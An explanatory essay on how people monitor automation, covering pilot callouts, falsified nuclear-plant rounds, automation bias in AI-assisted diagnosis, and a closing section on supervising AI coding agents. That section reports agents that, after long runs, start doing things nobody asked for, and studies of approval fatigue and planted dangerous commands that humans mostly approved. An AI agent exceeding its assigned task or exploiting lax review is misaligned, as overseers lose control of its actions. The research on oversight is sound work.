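Crews also failed to act on differences they could see. Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing if the aircraft is not stable by a set height, for example because it is too fast. Eleven of the 60 approaches were unstable at some point. Two crews stabilized the aircraft in time, one abandoned the landing as required, and the other eight continued. All eight aircraft were stable before touchdown, but one stabilized only at 200 feet and landed too far along the runway.

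### What pilots were thinking about

In *Thoughts in flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) had 18 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator towards New York. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilot whether he was thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something else, such as dinner.

When pilots managed the descent in the more automated way, they were thinking about the task at hand in 27% of their answers, compared with 50% when they used the less automated way. Thoughts about the rest of the flight were more common with more automation (56%) than with less (29%). Automation therefore seems to have freed these pilots to think ahead, as its designers intend. The share of unrelated thoughts was similar, at 18% with more automation and 21% with less. The comparison is rough, because pilots chose the mode themselves and only 24 of the 144 answers came from the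 less automated one.

How well the pilots were flying made more difference to mind wandering. They reported unrelated thoughts in 21% of their answers when they were meeting the required altitudes and speeds, and in 7% when they were missing them. Concentrating less when a flight is going well is sensible if the pilot can tell how it is going, but a pilot who hasn't detected a fault will think it is going well.

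Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, then measured missed checks directly. Sixteen pilots monitored the same type of simulator and had to make nine altitude callouts each. Two observations were lost, and pilots missed 35 (25%) of the remaining 142 callouts. Only one pilot made all nine. The other pilot in the cockpit worked for the experimenters and was told not to volunteer help, so the miss rate is for individual pilots rather than normal crews.

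Being busy made a large difference. Pilots made 82% of the callouts when they were free to monitor, and 42% when they were talking or operating equipment as the callout came due. But they were busy for only 26 of the 139 callouts for which the researchers could tell. They missed 15 of those, and 20 of the 113 that came due when they were free. If they had always been free and had still missed the same share, they would have missed

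139 × 20/113 ≈ 25

instead of 35. Keeping other tasks away from the callouts would have prevented about ten misses, assuming that being busy caused the whole difference, and left 25.

The pilots' performance did not decline during the monitoring periods, which averaged 16.5 minutes. Other tasks interrupted the pilots every few minutes, so they never kept the long, unbroken watch that tires people in laboratory studies of vigilance.

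Mind wandering may account for some of the remaining misses. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts at 36% of the prompts. During the final approach, which had pauses between altitude changes, they tended to let their minds wander when it would do no obvious harm. During the earlier descent, which had no such pauses, their minds wandered anyway and they missed callouts. This evidence is fairly weak, since unrelated thoughts predicted misses only when pilots reported them after the callout was due, up to two minutes later.

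UC Santa Barbara, Schooler's university, concluded in a press release that people are unlikely to get better at watching computers, no matter how carefully they are selected or trained. The experiment can't support that conclusion because it did not compare pilots with different training.

### When monitoring errors happen

In *What ASRS Data Tell About Inadequate Flight Crew Monitoring*, Sumwalt, Morrison and colleagues analysed 200 incident reports that NASA's voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System received between 1992 and 1996. They found that 76% of the monitoring errors began while the aircraft was climbing, descending, approaching to land, or waiting to start a descent the controller had already cleared.

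Berman's observations show a similar pattern, with 69% of monitoring deviations in climb and descent and only 6% in cruise. But most altitude calls are also due during climb and descent, and pilots tend to report altitude mistakes. When a crew overlooks a fuel reading in cruise, usually nothing happens and nobody reports it. Half of Berman's flights also lasted less than about 80 minutes, so neither study reveals much about fuel checks on long ocean crossings.

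Among the 170 reports that mentioned other flight tasks, programming the flight computer was the most common, appearing in 52. But in 40% of the reports, the crew was doing at most one other task when the error began. This surprised Sumwalt and colleagues, but it fits the simulator experiment. Pilots in that experiment missed more callouts when free than when busy because they were free most of the time.

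The flight crew detected the error in 100 reports, air traffic control in 84 and an onboard alerting system in 23, with some errors detected in two ways. The altitude error averaged 1,100 feet in the reports that gave it, slightly more than the usual vertical distance between aircraft at lower altitudes. All 200 incidents had some adverse consequence, so the data leave out errors that crews caught early enough to prevent one.

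### Readings from rooms nobody entered

Operators in a nuclear plant make rounds, walking a set route to read the instruments on pumps, tanks and other equipment. They log each value and compare it with its limits. Rounds are a more complete active monitoring routine than most in aviation or medicine because they have a fixed interval, a written record and an expected range for each reading.

In 1992, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice 92-30* warned plant owners that operators had falsified records by logging readings for rooms they had not visited. Investigators discovered this by comparing the times in the logs with electronic door records, which show when someone uses a pass to enter a room. If a reading had no matching entry, the operator had probably made it up.

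The comparison works because the door system is independent of the log. A supervisor who reads only the log sees a full page of normal values. The printed limits even help someone cheat by showing which numbers won't attract attention, and the previous shift's entries provide a plausible figure to copy.

Door-access data can't prove that operators made a proper check, since they may enter the room, glance around and copy the last reading. Requiring them to scan a code beside each instrument would show that they reached it, but not that they read the value. Similarly, a train driver can press the reset button without having seen the signal.

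An invented reading also misleads the next shift, who would know from a blank that nobody had checked. Suppose a bearing's temperature is rising by two degrees a shift, from 60 to 62 to 64, and the next operator skips the check and writes 60. Anyone who reads the log later may conclude that the earlier rise was a fluctuation.

The remedy depends on why people invent readings. Some may want to avoid a long walk, some may have too many rooms to visit in the time available, and some may think a particular room never needs checking. Dismukes and Berman could not reliably tell deliberate deviations from accidental ones by watching. As a way to learn more, they cite research on nuclear plant operators that combined observation with long interviews.

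### How each failure lowers the chance of detection

In the formula for detection delay, p is the chance that one scheduled check catches a deviation. If a crew skips a check, p is zero for that check. Suppose that pilots catch a fault 90% of the time when they look, but skip a third of their checks at random. Their overall p is

0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6

With checks every 30 minutes, the average delay rises from 18 minutes to 35.

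A late check lengthens the delay by however late it is, unless the crew was waiting for an alarm. If pilots check only when prompted, their p is zero for every fault that doesn't trigger the prompt.

A pilot who recites the answer without looking lowers p as much as one who skips the check, but the other pilot hears the correct response and has less reason to look for himself. An invented log entry also reduces p to zero while making the check appear complete. If operators invent one round in three and rounds are due every eight hours, the average delay, calculated the same way, rises from about five hours to more than nine.

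These figures optimistically assume that failures are spread evenly. On Berman's flights, crews with more deviations before take-off also tended to have more afterwards (a correlation of 0.54). Suppose half of crews have a p of 0.9 and the other half 0.3. The average p is still 0.6, but the average delay rises from 35 minutes to about 52 because the less careful crews take so long. An operator who never visits a particular room has a p of zero there on every shift he works.

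Repeated checks also fail together. In 2005, the pilots of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 took off from Cyprus with the cabin pressure control set to manual instead of automatic. They missed the setting during their preparation, in a checklist before starting the engines, and in the checklist after take-off. They lost consciousness from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died when the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed. If three independent checks each caught a wrong setting 90% of the time, all three would miss it only one time in a thousand. But a pilot who expects to see a switch in the right position may expect it just as strongly the second and third time.

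Sometimes a fault produces the expected reading for a while. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Monitoring Matters* (2013) describes a Boeing 737 approaching Bournemouth in 2007. The automatic throttle disconnected while the aircraft was slowing down, and neither pilot noticed the flashing warning. They expected the speed to fall, so the airspeed looked normal at first. The captain noticed the problem only after finishing the landing checklist, when the aircraft was ten knots below the selected speed. It stalled as he tried to climb away, but the crew regained control and landed safely. Checking the throttle's status would have revealed the fault sooner than checking the speed.

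### Remedies and the evidence for them

The Flight Safety Foundation's *A Practical Guide for Improving Flight Path Monitoring* (2014) makes 20 recommendations. A working group of airlines, pilots' unions, government agencies and others wrote it. The group, which included Dismukes and Sumwalt, drew on its own expertise and on practices some airlines already used. The Civil Aviation Authority's guidance covers similar ground and includes comparison with expected values in its definition of monitoring.

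Both documents recommend that pilots schedule their other work around monitoring. The Flight Safety Foundation asks crews to learn the predictable points in a flight where a flight-path error is most likely, and to plan their tasks accordingly. Sumwalt and colleagues had already recommended leaving paperwork, passenger announcements and preparations for arrival until the aircraft is level. This takes little effort and probably helps, but none of these studies compared crews assigned to do it with crews who were not. The estimate from Casner and Schooler's data, ten fewer misses out of 35, suggests a worthwhile but limited benefit.

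The Civil Aviation Authority describes good task management as scheduling, sharing and shedding work. Sharing can fail if the rules conflict. Sumwalt and colleagues found an airline that required one pilot to do nothing but monitor and control the aircraft, but also had that pilot program the flight computer whenever the autopilot was on. Another airline gave the programming to the other pilot during climbs and descents. Sumwalt and colleagues judged this much sounder based on the incident reports, not on a comparison of the two airlines' results.

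A second person would be a powerful safeguard if the two people made mistakes independently. Two pilots who each caught 60% of faults would then catch 84% together. In practice, monitoring captains corrected 27.9% of the deviations made by first officers who were flying, while monitoring first officers corrected only 12.1% of those made by captains. First officers may have noticed fewer deviations or been reluctant to speak up. Adding more people doesn't guarantee detection either. In the 2013 San Francisco crash that Casner and Schooler describe, none of the four pilots in the cockpit noticed that the aircraft had become too slow.

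Some captains begin a trip by telling the first officer that they expect to make mistakes and want to hear about them. Dismukes and Berman recommend this, and also that one pilot point at a newly entered altitude while the other confirms it aloud. The pointing procedure resembles Japanese pointing and calling, which has some laboratory support, though not for this task. Dismukes and Berman say their proposed remedies still need experimental tests.

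The Flight Safety Foundation also tells airlines to review procedures that their own training and standards pilots don't enforce. This may be the most useful advice for the 1,000-foot call. Dismukes and Berman doubt that telling pilots to try harder will change much. They suggest accepting that the chime will often prompt the call and concentrating on preventing wrong altitude settings. Nuclear plants could likewise ask whether a room that operators keep skipping needs a visit every shift or whether a remote sensor could monitor it instead.

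The best available figure on monitoring and outcomes comes from airline safety audits, in which observers ride along on normal flights. Crews the observers rated poor or marginal at monitoring mismanaged three times as many errors as crews rated good or outstanding. But an observer who has just watched a crew mishandle an error is likely to rate its monitoring lower, so the two measures are not independent. The Civil Aviation Authority's contractor watched training evaluations at six airlines and ran a monitoring trial in a Flybe simulator, but the summary of the guidance gives no result from the trial.

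Training with hidden faults has more experimental support, although it comes from other settings. The Civil Aviation Authority lists subtle failures that instructors can introduce in a simulator, and Dismukes and Berman suggest secretly asking one pilot to make a mistake for the other to catch. Pilots would learn from these exercises that they had missed a check, which they rarely find out otherwise because something else usually prevents any harm. In the experiments with diagnostic aids, people who had seen the aid fail made fewer mistakes later, but only when it failed in the same way. Instructors would therefore need to vary the faults and include some that trigger no warning lights.

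## AI-assisted diagnosis

Like a pilot watching an autopilot, a doctor who reads scans with AI has to notice when software that is usually right makes a mistake. She can't use a waypoint check as it stands, because nobody works out beforehand what a patient's scan should show. The nearest equivalent is to record her own finding before she sees the AI's. Recent studies suggest that this makes mistakes easier to trace, though doctors still abandon some correct findings when the AI disagrees.

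### What Ong and colleagues propose

Of the ten people who wrote the 2026 proposal, three work in Lufthansa's flight safety department and most of the others are eye specialists. Ong and colleagues present the recorded checks as a way for pilots to stay engaged with the flight. For clinics they propose other measures:

| Proposal | What happens | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided practice | Doctors handle a minimum number of cases without AI | Keep up their skills and provide a baseline |
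| Agreement tracking | The hospital monitors how often doctors and the AI agree | Detect overreliance |
| Surprise breaks | The hospital withdraws the AI without warning | See whether staff can work safely without it |
| Structured debriefs | Doctors look back on decisions they made with AI | Reinforce accountability and situation awareness |

None of these is an active monitoring routine. Unaided practice is closer to the hand-flying that airlines encourage when workload is low or weather is good. Agreement tracking gives managers a statistic, and a surprise break tests the staff. A debrief comes after the doctor has made the decision. Ong and colleagues liken debriefs to pilots' waypoints, but a crew checks its fuel at a waypoint while it can still turn back.

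They also suggest simulations in which the AI fails, and note that the European Union requires pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years. This proposal has better support than the others because of the experiments with diagnostic aids.

Another plausible suggestion is to keep AI from trainees until they have basic competence. But Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies. Their study was retrospective and covered only six doctors, so it doesn't settle the question.

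### How reading scans differs from flying

A flight is one continuous process, so a crew that misses a fuel leak at one waypoint can still find it at the next. A radiologist sees a series of separate patients, and she can't find a tumour she missed on one scan by looking at the next patient's. If she looks carefully at only one scan in ten, she may not find the tumours she missed on the others until those patients fall ill or return for their next screening.

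She also learns much less from the outcome. A crew knows within hours how much fuel was left at landing, but it can take months or years for her to discover that she missed something on a scan she called clear.

Lazarus (2026), a physician, makes a broader objection in *AI in medicine vs. aviation*. He argues that automatic landing works because the runway is fixed and the physics predictable, whereas in the hardest medical cases people may not even agree on the goal. This is true of difficult consultations but less true of screening, where doctors look for the same disease in thousands of similar images. Even so, screening has no equivalent of a flight plan. A patient's age and earlier scans show what is likely, but they provide a much weaker expected value than a flight plan's 39.0 tonnes at a waypoint.

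Some faults in medical AI persist from patient to patient. If a software update makes the AI worse at spotting tumours, it stays worse until somebody notices. A clinic could look for such a fault by having doctors read a sample of scans without AI, but the sample would have to be very large.

### Reading a sample of scans unaided

Suppose a clinic reads 10,000 scans a year and 1% of the patients have the disease. Doctors read 5% of the scans, chosen at random, before they see the AI's result. The number of diseased scans in that sample is, on average,

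10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5

The clinic wants to know whether the AI still finds 90% of diseased cases, as it did when the clinic bought it, or only 80%. This percentage is the AI's sensitivity. The chance that it finds all five is

0.9⁵ = 0.59 at 90% sensitivity

0.8⁵ = 0.33 at 80% sensitivity

A perfect score is therefore quite likely from the good AI and not at all unusual from the worse one. Four out of five is also common with either. To have an 80% chance of telling 80% sensitivity from a standard of 90%, at the usual threshold, the clinic would need about

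(1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2))² / 0.1² ≈ 85

diseased cases. At five a year, that takes 17 years. To get them in one year, doctors would have to read 8,500 of the 10,000 scans unaided. The calculation also assumes that the clinic knows which scans are diseased. If the doctor and the AI both miss a tumour, the clinic will count that scan as healthy.

The sample does little for individual patients either. An AI with 90% sensitivity misses ten of the year's 100 diseased cases, and a random 5% of scans would include, on average, one missed case every two years, which doctors would have a chance to catch in their unaided readings. The sample is much better for detecting a rise in false alarms, because nearly all the scans are from healthy patients. If the AI began to flag 10% of healthy patients instead of 5%, false alarms in the sample would rise from about 25 to about 50, which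 the clinic should notice.

Agreement tracking has a similar weakness. Suppose the AI flags 5% of healthy scans, or 495 a year, and misses ten diseased ones. A doctor who checks everything and is always right will disagree with it 505 times. Another doctor dismisses all the false alarms but never questions a scan that the AI calls clear, so she disagrees 495 times. Their agreement rates are 94.95% and 95.05%, so a manager could not tell from these figures that the second doctor had missed ten patients. Agreement tracking could still expose a doctor who accepts every AI result, since her rate would be 100%.

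### Recording a judgement first

A doctor can get much closer to an active monitoring routine by writing down her own finding for every scan, then looking at the AI's result and explaining any difference. Her finding serves as the expected value, and it is independent of the AI as long as she hasn't already seen the AI's answer.

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) recommends that doctors explicitly confirm AI recommendations before these enter the medical record. Confirmation alone is a weaker check than examining the scan, because a doctor can confirm a recommendation without looking at the scan.

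A doctor who writes down a judgement first may still abandon it after seeing the AI's advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a pathology experiment in which participants assessed each case independently before seeing the AI's advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but there was a 7% rate of automation bias, meaning cases in which someone gave up a correct assessment for the AI's wrong one. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. Because participants judged first, the experiment can't show how many more wrong answers they would have accepted if they had seen the AI's advice from the start.

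A doctor's judgement before seeing the AI's suggestion is worth recording, because without it nobody can tell whether the AI misled her or she would have made the same mistake alone. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. The paper describes this gap as characteristic of automation bias. Some of it may be, but software probably makes more mistakes on difficult cases, and clinicians would do worse on those anyway.

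A trial with lung pathologists could separate automation bias from errors they would have made anyway, because they diagnosed the same cases with and without AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 5,264 diagnoses made with AI. The AI's suggestion was wrong in 120 of them, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 93 of those 120. In 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without AI, and the other 12 had changed from right to wrong. Another 477 diagnoses changed from wrong to right with AI.

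Twelve out of 5,264 is very few, but it is a larger share of the diagnoses that the AI could have spoiled. Pathologists gave the correct final diagnosis in 26 of the 120 cases, and one case fits neither group. So they can have been right without AI in at most

26 + 12 + 1 = 39

of the 120 cases, and they lost at least 12 of those 39 correct diagnoses, or 31%, when they used it. People also vary from one reading to the next, so the AI may not have caused all 12 changes. And this was a crossover trial, in which some pathologists used AI first and read the cases unaided later. Their unaided diagnoses were not judgements made in advance, and they may have remembered the AI's suggestion.

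#### Keeping the two opinions apart

A chatbot's opinion can also depend on the doctor's. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which clinicians used AI either as a first opinion or as a second opinion after giving their own. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), both arrangements led to better diagnoses than conventional resources, but the trial didn't show that clinicians working with the AI did better than the AI alone.

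The researchers then compared the clinicians' and the AI's answers in 58 cases, half from each arrangement. The AI's answer included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when it worked independently and in 48% when it had received those diagnoses. For recommended next steps, complete overlap rose from 24% to 52%.

This defeats the purpose of a second opinion. A clinician who sees the AI repeat her own three diagnoses will probably take that as confirmation. About 96% of participants in both groups said the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence. To avoid this problem, she should record her diagnoses where the AI can't read them and ask for its opinion without mentioning them. Software that only marks suspicious spots on an image doesn't have this problem.

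Another approach is to hide the AI's output when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment with clinicians who treat acute respiratory failure at hospitals in nine American states. They judged three cases without AI and then six with it, and the software withheld some predictions from half of the clinicians. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more conditions. Some of them may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the AI had found nothing. A hospital that tries surprise breaks from AI should therefore make it obvious when the AI is off.

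### Planting known cases

Airport baggage scanners test screeners, who rarely see a real weapon, by occasionally inserting the image of one into the X-ray of an ordinary bag. When a screener spots the image and presses a button, the machine shows that it was a test, which gives her the prompt feedback that radiologists lack.

A clinic could do something similar by planting old scans whose diagnosis a biopsy has since confirmed. At fewer than two a week, it could plant in one year the 85 diseased cases that would take 17 years to collect by random sampling. If the clinic only wants to know whether the AI has become worse, it can run the software on the archived scans overnight, without involving doctors. Planted cases are useful for testing the doctor and the AI together.

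For that purpose, the clinic has to choose scans that the AI gets wrong. Among 85 ordinary diseased cases, an AI with 90% sensitivity would miss only eight or nine, so a doctor who accepted all its answers would still score about 90%. A test of 40 tumours that the AI had missed would quickly reveal her reliance on it. The mistakes should vary in kind, like the hidden faults in simulator training.

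However, planting cases can change how doctors read scans. Adding 85 diseased scans to the clinic's 100 real diseased scans raises the disease rate from 1% to 1.8%, and doctors who expect more tumours may look harder than they would without tests. That may be good for patients, but the test score would then overstate how doctors perform without testing. The clinic also has to remove each planted scan before anybody writes to the patient. The tests don't measure whether the doctor was right about the real scans, so they can supplement a recorded first judgement but not replace it.

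### The colonoscopy study

Ong and colleagues support their concern about lost skills with a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked at how often doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. After that, the examination date determined whether the software was on.

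| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of 6.0 percentage points without AI had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. It remained significant after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

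The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the drop in detection. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that a heavier workload could have lowered detection, and doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience would lose their skill in three months. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find.

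The last row of the table gives another reason for doubt. If the doctors had only become worse at working without AI, they should have found at least as many adenomas with it as they did before AI was introduced. Instead, the detection rate with AI was 25.3%, against 28.4% before. That difference could be chance, but it would also fit a change in the patients or the workload that affected every examination. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the explanation that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. In a later reply to critics, they called their work hypothesis-generating.

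#### Studies that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The researchers measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, rather than an adenoma, during an examination. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's rate after the AI period differed significantly from its rate before.

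For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times what they had been before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69, so the Norwegian result counts against a loss that large but does not rule out a smaller one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI.

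A Japanese hospital provides a partial test of that idea, because it installed AI in only half of its examination rooms. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in the rooms without AI over three years. But doctors may have improved with practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a recent review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, which seems fair.

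#### Skill and momentary awareness

The Polish result, if correct, concerns how well doctors work without AI after months of using it. It doesn't measure whether a doctor is paying attention at a given moment while the AI is on. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias in the case at hand from a gradual change in the tasks doctors practise. A monitoring routine is meant to help with the first problem, but it would not teach a doctor to spot flat, pale growths if she has lost that skill.

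There is less evidence about how AI affects people's attention while they are using it. Zhou describes an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance over colonoscopy videos when AI marked the growths. They may have been searching less or searching more efficiently.

The letter recommends unaided practice and separate records of performance with and without AI. Both are reasonable responses to a possible loss of skill, but the records would reveal a decline only in large groups of doctors. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% takes about 820 examinations in each period, by the approximation used for the faulty fuel gauge. The Polish doctors averaged 42 each in the first period, so a hospital could not tell from such records which of them had got worse.

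Unaided practice may also harm patients. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. If a hospital did 50 of every 1,000 colonoscopies without AI, that eight-point difference would leave adenomas undetected in four more patients. The true number may be lower, since several studies of routine practice found no benefit from the AI. But *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes an American study that did find a benefit, across more than 334,000 colonoscopies. Practising on recorded videos would avoid the risk to patients, but doctors wouldn't practise handling the camera.

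### Machines that adjust treatment continuously

The comparison with flying fits machines that control a patient's treatment from minute to minute better. Some ventilators adjust the oxygen they supply to keep the patient's blood oxygen at a target, and some insulin pumps change the dose every few minutes based on readings from a glucose sensor. Such treatment, like a flight, is one continuous process, and a fault can persist from one check to the next.

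The choice of value to record matters a great deal. In this invented example, a ventilator is keeping a patient's blood oxygen at 94% while his lungs get worse:

| Time | Blood oxygen | Oxygen in the supplied air |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 94% | 40% |
| 09:00 | 94% | 45% |
| 10:00 | 94% | 52% |
| 11:00 | 94% | 60% |

A nurse who records only blood oxygen will see a stable patient all morning, because the machine supplies more oxygen as the patient gets worse. The decline shows in the percentage of oxygen the machine supplies. To make tracking that percentage a full monitoring routine, the doctor could write down at 08:00 that she expects the patient to need 40% or less by noon, and ask the nurse to call her if it goes above 50%. The nurse would then call at 10:00, when it is above that limit.

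The ventilator should also sound an alarm at 50%. Somebody still has to find out whether the patient's lungs are getting worse or the sensor has slipped off the finger, in which case the ventilator is correcting a problem that doesn't exist. A blood sample would settle this because it doesn't depend on the sensor. Similarly, a person with an insulin pump can check the sensor against a finger-prick test. If the tube has come out of the skin, the pump will still record the insulin as delivered, just as an aircraft's flow meters record some leaked fuel as delivered to the engine. High glucose despite a large recorded dose is a reason to check the tube.

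An hourly check cannot replace an alarm for detecting a loose ventilator hose. Given the results for anaesthetic charts, writing values down may not make staff more attentive in general. But a required check could make more difference for a nurse beside an automatic ventilator, who has less reason to look at the machine than an anaesthetist who is adjusting the treatment.

Staff also need to know what to do when the values don't match what they expect. Ong and colleagues describe a rule that pilots who no longer understand what the automation is doing should reduce it step by step, or switch it off, until they know what is going on. They draw a parallel with automatic anaesthesia, where doctors have to recognise when a patient is drifting outside the expected limits and take over by hand. The doctors on duty can only do this if they can still run the anaesthetic manually, which is a good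 reason for them to practise without the automation.

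## Supervising AI agents

An AI agent is a program that plans its own steps and carries them out with tools, for example by editing files, running commands or sending messages. A developer can leave one to work for an hour on fixing a fault in a billing program, and an office worker can have one collect figures from fifty spreadsheets. An early mistake can affect all of the agent's later steps.

Most of the published data concern programmers. They usually either approve each action before the agent takes it or review the result after the agent finishes. People who approve actions one by one approve nearly all of them, including most of the dangerous commands planted in one large test. At one company where AI tripled the volume of code changes, a growing share of the changes got no human review.

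### Approving each action

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to require users' approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show carelessness. If 1% of the commands were harmful and a user rejected exactly those, she would approve 99%.

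In one study, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in an environment set up for the test, and partway through, each received one approval request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. The decline looks like habit, much as train drivers learn to press a reset button without thinking. But the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along, which would explain part of the decline.

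The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, though not on what.

Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, an automatic check that blocks risky actions. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 that it missed. At their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16. With a person behind the automatic check, detection would have been

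(937 + 6) / 1,053 = 89.6%

so the person would have added very little. Someone who saw far fewer requests might read each one more carefully, but the test didn't examine that. Anthropic sells Claude Code and has an interest in showing that it can run with fewer interruptions. Its announcement also doesn't give the share of harmless commands that auto mode blocked in this test.

Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval. Some rejections are probably matters of taste, but users know what they want built and can compare the plan with it, whereas they seldom have any expectation about the agent's next command. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, in which people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A language model sorted and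 attributed the decisions, so the figures are rough.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. People who keep that setting no longer see most actions in advance. Anthropic still recommends that they personally review high-stakes changes to systems their customers depend on.

### Stepping in while the agent works

People rely less on individual approvals as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop. Anthropic sees the higher interruption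 rate as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent.

That may be right, but there are other explanations. A beginner who approves each action can refuse a bad one without it counting as an interruption. Experienced users may also set longer tasks, which leave more time to interrupt. The figures cover only actual interruptions, so they don't measure how often somebody should have stepped in. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

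Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched their agents in real time. They tended to give an agent small tasks, which it finished quickly, and checked the result afterwards. When they noticed trouble partway through, it was often because the agent was taking unusually long. One developer had found that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent starts doing things nobody asked for.

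Supervisors can't read everything their agents write as it appears. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) cites measurements of coding agents that produce 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. An average adult reads about five tokens per second. A single agent therefore writes six to nine times as fast as its supervisor can read, and many supervisors run several agents at once.

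### Several agents at once

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran agents in parallel. Eight typically ran three at once. They started the extra agents to fill the time they would otherwise spend waiting for the first. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the agents took effort, and some discovered that an agent had been idle because nobody had answered its question.

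An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in "when I need to". This works only if he can tell when he needs to, which is difficult while he is absorbed in another session. The developers in the interviews used elapsed time as one cue, which required only a clock and an expected duration. If an installation that should take two or three minutes was still running after ten, they went to look.

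Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that shows what each agent is doing and flags agents that have finished or are waiting for an answer. It includes a planning tool that works out which tasks can run at the same time. Sixteen developers did one set of six small programming tasks with the dashboard and another set without it, with 20 minutes for each. With the dashboard, they completed 63% more tasks per minute, and the peak number of agents they had running at once averaged 3.3 instead of 2.3.

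However, participants didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong. They also didn't have to review the code. The trial therefore shows that people can keep more agents busy with the planning tool and display, but not that they would notice a mistake an agent hadn't flagged. Participants received both tools together, so either could have produced the gain.

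### Reviewing the finished code

Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague reviews before they are merged into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. The developers reached this goal about ten months later, by which time AI had written around 90% of the pull requests.

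| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing them, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

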